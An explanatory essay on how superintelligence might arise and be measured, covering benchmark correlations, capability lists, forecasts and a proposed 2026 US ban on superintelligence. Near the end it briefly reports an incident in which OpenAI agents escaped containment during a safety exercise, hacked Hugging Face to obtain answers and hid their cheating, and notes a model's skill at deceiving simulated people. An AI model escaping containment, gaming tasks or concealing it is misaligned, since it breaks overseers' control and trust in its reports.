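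Copying probably makes the most practical difference. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. Better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together multiply the effective supply of computing power by about 11 each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), so developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. Without the growth in spending, the supply would grow by a factor of 4.5 each year, and the same increase would take about two years.

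But identical copies add less judgement than the same number of different people. If nine people each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Nine copies that always make the same mistakes are still right only 70% of the time.

Sharing experience has limits too. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that synchronise regularly, so each knows what any of them learned in the previous hour. But Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them. People face a similar problem. In the blicket experiments, adults who only watched someone else's tests learned less than those who ran their own.

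### Does narrow bandwidth make people think?

The first of the six advantages may have a cost. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whose argument Genewein and colleagues summarise, compares minds by a ratio he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = internal processing capacity / rate of input and output

People have a high embodiment factor because they can think much more than they can say. To explain a complicated idea in a few words, they need compact concepts and a good model of what the listener already knows. A machine that can send an entire database doesn't need to summarise it, so it may never learn to form such concepts, or may form very different ones. If Lawrence is right, more bandwidth could leave a machine worse at abstraction.

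Today's models get many abstractions ready-made from human writing. Genewein and colleagues think this helps to some degree but are unsure whether it is enough. Developers could also restrict a machine's bandwidth on purpose. But GPT-6 Astra, despite its compact shorthand, did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept a fuller record than when it had only its notes. These games are short, though, while Lawrence's argument is about concepts that people developed over a lifetime or over many generations.

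### Speed, numbers and quality

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom's definitions of three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

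*Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference between a faster mind and a group of minds with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Groups do better when the work divides easily, such as checking a million documents. It also suggests that a fast enough mind could do anything a comparable group could, except perhaps work that benefits from varied knowledge and approaches.

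Faster processing leads to speed superintelligence, and copying and shared experience lead to collective superintelligence. None of the six advantages leads as directly to quality superintelligence. Larger working memory comes closest, since Bostrom thinks it might let a machine grasp intuitively what people can only work out step by step. He also suggests that machines could have new mental modules. People see without effort because much of the brain is dedicated to vision, but they have to use general-purpose thought to write software. A mind with a module for programming might notice bugs as easily as people recognize objects.

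Bostrom argues that each form could eventually create the other two. If so, which form comes first might not matter much in the long run. But his argument assumes that fast or numerous human-level minds could work out how to build a qualitatively better one.

### How far above the experts?

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) considers how much better than human experts a mind could become. It divides expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen. Human simulations usually include only about three causal factors and six steps. For example, one professor used inflation, unemployment and exchange rates to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because he had not allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive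 factories. A machine could include that factor and many others, and correct its model whenever a prediction failed.

Small improvements in this skill can make a large difference. In a forecasting tournament run by Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants did 100 days ahead. Some of these "superforecasters" divided only a few hours a day among many questions, so Sotala doubts that they considered far more factors than the other participants.

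Lawrence doubts that such gains can continue indefinitely, because errors accumulate the further ahead one forecasts. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful forecast, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slowness of nerve signals all restrict human intelligence, but none of them determines where more intelligence stops being useful. He also cites a study of gifted Americans in which about 4% of those in the bottom quarter of the top 1% of ability had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of those in the top quarter and 19% of people with one-in-10,000 ability. This is evidence that greater ability remains useful within the human range, though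 patents also depend on opportunity and the figures don't cover ability beyond that range.

The room for improvement probably varies widely between fields. It should be large in mathematics and software, where a machine can practise and get quick feedback, and smaller in long-range political forecasting, where experts have done no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Sotala thinks a superhuman AI could not plan for every contingency but could adapt to events faster than people, much as a chess master beats a novice without calculating the whole game.

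### A score without a human checklist

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula, the Legg-Hutter score, adds up an agent's results in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and each μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, such as a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. This weighting builds in Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the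 next.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the third and none in the others would score about 0.001, while a generalist that earned half the reward in each would score 0.14. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low for the same reason.

The formula needs no list of abilities because any ability that earns reward counts, including one that no human has. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward only by doing the opposite of what it did last time, so it needs memory. In another, it must climb a playground slide without reward before it gets a larger reward on the way down, so it needs to plan. Human level has no special place on this scale, and Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very highly because so much of the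 brain is specialised for the human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, gets the maximum score.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never establish it. Testers could still estimate the score from a sample of environments.

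The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that measuring program length on a different kind of computer can change which of two agents scores higher. Any single complicated task, such as running a hospital, has almost no effect on the total score, however much people care about that task. Genewein and colleagues use the score only as a guide. It supports their view that intelligence is a continuum, but they don't use it to decide where AGI ends and ASI begins.

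### More of the same, or a new kind of thought?

Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to an ASI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, since an AGI could take all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. But it defines AGI as fully general and argues that humans are not, so its conclusion doesn't apply to a system at the level of the median adult. Even many copies of such a system might not be enough, since a million median adults might never prove a theorem that one excellent mathematician could.

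A real AGI would have a better chance than those adults, because it would already be superhuman at many things by the time its weakest abilities reached the human median. The hard part is combining the copies. Human groups benefit from dividing up work and from having members with different skills, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models can benefit from differences in skill. In the experiments, teams of AI programmers and personal assistants often did worse than a single agent, which suggests that adding agents does not automatically improve results.

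Genewein and colleagues also take seriously the opposing view that superintelligence needs a new quality of thought. They use Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one. They place most of AI's achievements in the first two and suggest that the third may distinguish an ASI. Their Abstraction Barrier is one reason to doubt that current methods will achieve this. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposes testing whether an AI could arrive at general relativity with only the information Einstein had.

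That test would be very demanding, but a machine that passed it would only match Einstein, one of the best human thinkers. It would do so using an ability that Chace's list already includes under the invention of variables. A new quality in Bostrom's sense would have to go beyond anything people can do in practice.

Psychologists who study humans are unlikely to have a name for such an ability, because factor analysis finds abilities by comparing people and so cannot find one that nobody has. Researchers who studied only chimpanzees would likewise never discover algebra. Quality is arguably not just another kind of speed. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation by hand, but the calculation might take longer than the person's life, and the person could follow each step without understanding the result.

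The first view seems more likely to be right for tasks that divide easily and provide quick feedback, because copies can work separately and discard what fails. The case for a new quality is stronger where progress depends on concepts nobody has yet formed. Researchers could recognise such a quality if a machine kept solving problems that whole fields had failed to solve, but they could not test for it in advance.

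## How well capability lists predict AI progress

A machine with ten of Calum Chace's 21 capabilities would be about halfway to superintelligence only if the capabilities were separate steps of similar size. The other eleven might arrive almost together if one underlying ability drives most of the 21, but if each needs its own research, the last could take longer than all the rest.

### Do abilities rise together?

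Researchers can apply factor analysis to AI models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Before his work on the DeepMind taxonomy, Burnell did this with another team in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Using scores from 29 models, they found three related factors: comprehension, reasoning and basic text prediction. Models that were strong at comprehension tended to be strong at reasoning too, with a correlation of 0.51, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

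Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a much stronger common factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation in models' scores on 12 tests. Every test had a loading of at least 0.64 on this factor, and the average was 0.81. Scores on two tests with that average loading and nothing else in common should have a correlation of about 0.66 (0.81 × 0.81). Ilić and Gignac had to add a second, weaker factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge to make their model fit.

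*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. A different choice of tests might have produced a weaker factor.

The choice of models matters as well. In their *ADELE technical blog*, the developers of the ADeLe difficulty scales blame the conflicting results partly on changes over time in which AI systems researchers had available to test. Mixing old and new models can even create a common factor where none exists. Suppose four models have these scores:

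| Model | Year | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at vision. Across all four models, however, the two skills have a correlation of 0.95 because developers improved both between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the same warning about real data in *Benchmark scores are well correlated*. In its *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79). Some of this correlation must come from models improving over time, but it would be surprising if all of it did.

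Forecasts based on a list of capabilities depend heavily on whether those capabilities share a common factor. Suppose each of 21 capabilities has an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance that all 21 arrive by then is 0.8²¹, or just under 1%. If a single ability drives all of them, the chance is 80%. The correlations suggest that the true chance lies somewhere in the wide range between these two figures.

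Factor analysis can't identify capabilities that every model lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did for long-term memory storage, no factor appears because the scores don't vary. The same is true of abilities that nearly all people share. Lists of missing capabilities consist largely of those that every model lacks, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about.

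A strong general factor among models does not mean that their abilities match people's. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put both on one scale, and tries four scales instead. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. A set of models could therefore have a strong general factor and still lack half of what people can do.

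### One ability or many

The correlations between benchmark scores have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent one, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

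Epoch AI found that the largest component of the benchmark scores, to which every benchmark contributed positively, accounted for about half the variation. A second component, only borderline significant, separated models that were good at operating computers from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at the computer-use end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product, which is slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

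Those scores date from around November 2025. An internal Claude model has since found the core algorithm in a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the weakness in mathematics did not last. Outsiders can't tell whether the weakness disappeared because Claude became more capable in general or because Anthropic worked on it specifically.

A better test would use a clean benchmark of an unusual ability and check whether scores on it follow the common factor. Robot control comes close to such a test, and the results are mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 improved on tasks outside its explicit training, which is what one would expect if the common factor reflects a deep, general ability, but GPT-6 Astra's mastery of abstract games did not carry over to robots.

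The distinction affects forecasts based on capability lists. A developer in a deep world might fill a gap without working on it, whereas in a contingent world each gap lasts until someone pays to close it. Epoch AI doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many abilities developers could add one at a time, but progress would then depend on continued investment.

### Predicting success on unseen tasks

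Zhou and colleagues, who developed ADeLe, tested a more modest kind of prediction, whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly. They trained a simple classifier on the 18 demand levels of each question a model had already attempted and whether the model had answered it correctly. The classifier predicted results on new questions better than methods that used the questions' wording, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not encountered.

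Classifiers that use demand levels have an advantage on new tasks, probably because they learn patterns that apply across subjects. For example, one may learn that a model fails when a question needs more than level 3 reasoning, which also applies to law or cookery. A classifier that relies on wording may learn only that the model does badly on chemistry questions. This is the best argument for well-designed scales over a list of yes-or-no items.

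But these predictions are about existing models. The scales help identify which jobs a model with level 3 reasoning will fail at, but they don't predict when its successor will reach level 4.

### Dated claims

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that a score of 100% on their scale was unlikely within a year, because the field still had to solve major problems such as invented facts and continual learning. Their forecast looks right. In autumn 2026, leading models still invented some facts, and published methods of continual learning still caused forgetting.

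The forecast by Hendrycks and colleagues was also safe, because a score of 100% requires every item and failure on a single one was enough to make them right. Predicting which of GPT-5's weaknesses would disappear first required a separate forecast for each domain.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how badly a current score can mislead. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and by November the top score, under a more generous harness, was 100%. One way this can happen is that a test rewards only complete success on a long task. If a task has 50 steps and each must go right, then:

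| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Measuring only finished tasks would show almost no ability and then a sudden leap, even though each step had only become more reliable. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for individual levels, so this calculation illustrates the problem but does not reproduce the benchmark's scoring. A score near zero shows that something is missing, but not how much. An item on a capability list can also mislead in the other direction, as reading scans did in Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists.

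### Items as targets

Once a list of capabilities is published, developers can train on tasks similar to the items on it, as some may have done for ARC-AGI-3. A higher score then no longer proves that the general ability has improved.

The most famous items on a capability list are especially likely to be mastered soon. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract the most attention. A list of today's failures therefore includes many of the problems that developers are most likely to work on next. If AI masters half the items within a year, this may be better evidence of developers' priorities than of how much of human ability AI has yet to match.

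Vague items have the opposite problem, because nobody can establish that a machine has met them. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. With a year to go, some of the tasks are much easier to judge than others:

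| Task in the bet | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learn a new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Top models solve the games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are simpler than most commercial games |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | AI-written proofs of famous results come with versions for the proof checker Lean, but the task covers arbitrary proofs |
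| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Fable 5.2 produced a working operating system, but starting up on a laptop does not prove that it has no bugs |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Depends on the judge |

The task about proofs is the easiest to judge because software checks whether a translation is valid, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original. People could still dispute whether machines had met the item about books years after machines became able to write them. Most of Chace's entries, which set no thresholds, are more like the item about books.

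### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Some academics think the listed capabilities that AI still lacks no longer matter. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues, a group of four that includes two philosophers, argued that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, once people make fair comparisons and stop taking humans as the measure of everything.

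Starting from Turing, Chen and colleagues argue that AI systems do many of the intelligent things people do, and that the best of them can handle more than one kind of problem. They then answer the usual objections, including that language models have no bodies and don't set their own goals. In their view, general intelligence requires neither a body nor self-chosen goals. If they are right, several of Chace's items are features of human intelligence that intelligence in general doesn't require.

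This reply works better for some items than for others. It is reasonable to drop sensorimotor grounding, because a person who can't move is no less intelligent. Learning from experience is harder to dismiss, because an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would be seriously impaired, even if she could converse brilliantly.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, because benchmarks measure particular skills under controlled conditions. He thinks people who equate the two mistake better approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. Marcus also co-authored the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which GPT-5 scored only 57%.

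Chen and colleagues could reply that people also infer each other's intelligence from behavior, often under less controlled conditions than a benchmark provides. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest when a model passes a test but fails a slightly different version of the task, and weaker when it succeeds at many unfamiliar tasks.

The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) instead criticizes the question itself, and notes that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The switch matters because many people use the second term for a specific milestone, such as matching people at most cognitive tasks. A system can have broad, flexible intelligence without having reached that milestone.

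Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to use a list. Chen and colleagues treat the typical items as evidence, so a system with enough of them qualifies as AGI despite some gaps, while Hendrycks and colleagues require every item for a full score. The two groups could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

Forecasts depend just as heavily on the standard. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates are compatible with the claim that AGI already exists, because the milestone is far more demanding than the standards behind that claim. Since AI must outperform these professionals in every such occupation, the date depends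 on the occupation where this takes longest, just as reaching 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues depends on a system's weakest domain.

The dates also assume that the milestone will be reached this century. An expert who gives that an 80% chance, with a median date of 2050 if it happens, thinks there is only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050. But the panel answered before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and before any model came close to solving ARC-AGI-3, so some members might now give earlier dates.

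### A list with criminal penalties

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a list of AI capabilities into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause work on advanced AI until the department had set safety rules.

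Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. If Chen and colleagues are right about existing AI, that wording would probably have banned it. When the sponsors introduced the bill, the definition covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains, as well as systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

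The later wording is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but it is unclear from these summaries which humans a system must exceed. A model that outperforms the median adult in most domains may still be far behind experts in all of them. The result also depends on how one divides the domains, as it does with Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the following traits, and an examiner could at least try to test each of them:

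| Trait | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Compare the pace of research with and without the system | How much acceleration is "greatly" |
| Hacking into computers | Have it attack copies of protected systems | Whether a tool for finding security holes should count |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Compare people who have its help with people who don't | Whose performance matters, since help that is useless to an expert may be valuable to a novice |
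| Deceiving humans | Give it a reason to mislead someone | Whether the ability is enough if it hardly ever uses it |
| Modifying its own functions | Give it access to its own software | Whether saving notes that change its later behaviour counts |

Deception could mean the ability to deceive or the tendency to do so. If the ability is enough, GPT-5 already had this trait in 2025, since it was good at creating false beliefs in simulated people. If the tendency is what counts, whether a model has the trait depends on the situations an examiner tries.

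Acceleration is easier to measure, but measuring it doesn't settle the legal question. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On a simple reading, the pace without AI would have been less than 1.5 times the old one. A court would have to decide whether twice the old pace is "greatly" faster than that.

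The magazine Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the leading models of 2026. The sponsors say in their press release that existing models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties, which go up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

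The sponsors intend the bill partly to stop some existing abilities. Casar says in the press release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Looking for earlier signs makes sense because a government that waited for proof of superintelligence might act too late. Sanders also pointed to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating.

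The bill's sponsors have some support inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not take the gamble (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Marcus, writing about the first version of the bill, opposes a permanent ban but is open to a pause, perhaps of several years, and wants an AI agency (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

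A machine meets Chace's standard only if it has all 21 capabilities, so one false negative could hide a superintelligence, but a single false positive would rarely matter. Under the bill, a single trait is enough to make a system illegal, so false positives matter more. If each of six tests wrongly finds its trait in 5% of harmless systems, and the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless system fails at least one test is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

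The sponsors chose a simpler measure for the pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the new department would adjust every year. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, but can test for deception only once the model exists. However, computing power is an input, and as algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable systems with less of it, which is presumably one reason for the yearly adjustment.

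Casar told Roll Call that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which has a threshold, but in Reason's account the ban on precursor traits has none. Read literally, the ban could cover a small model that is good at deceiving people. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. The new bill would have to define that term, which the current bill uses once without a definition, and specify how much of the work people must still do.
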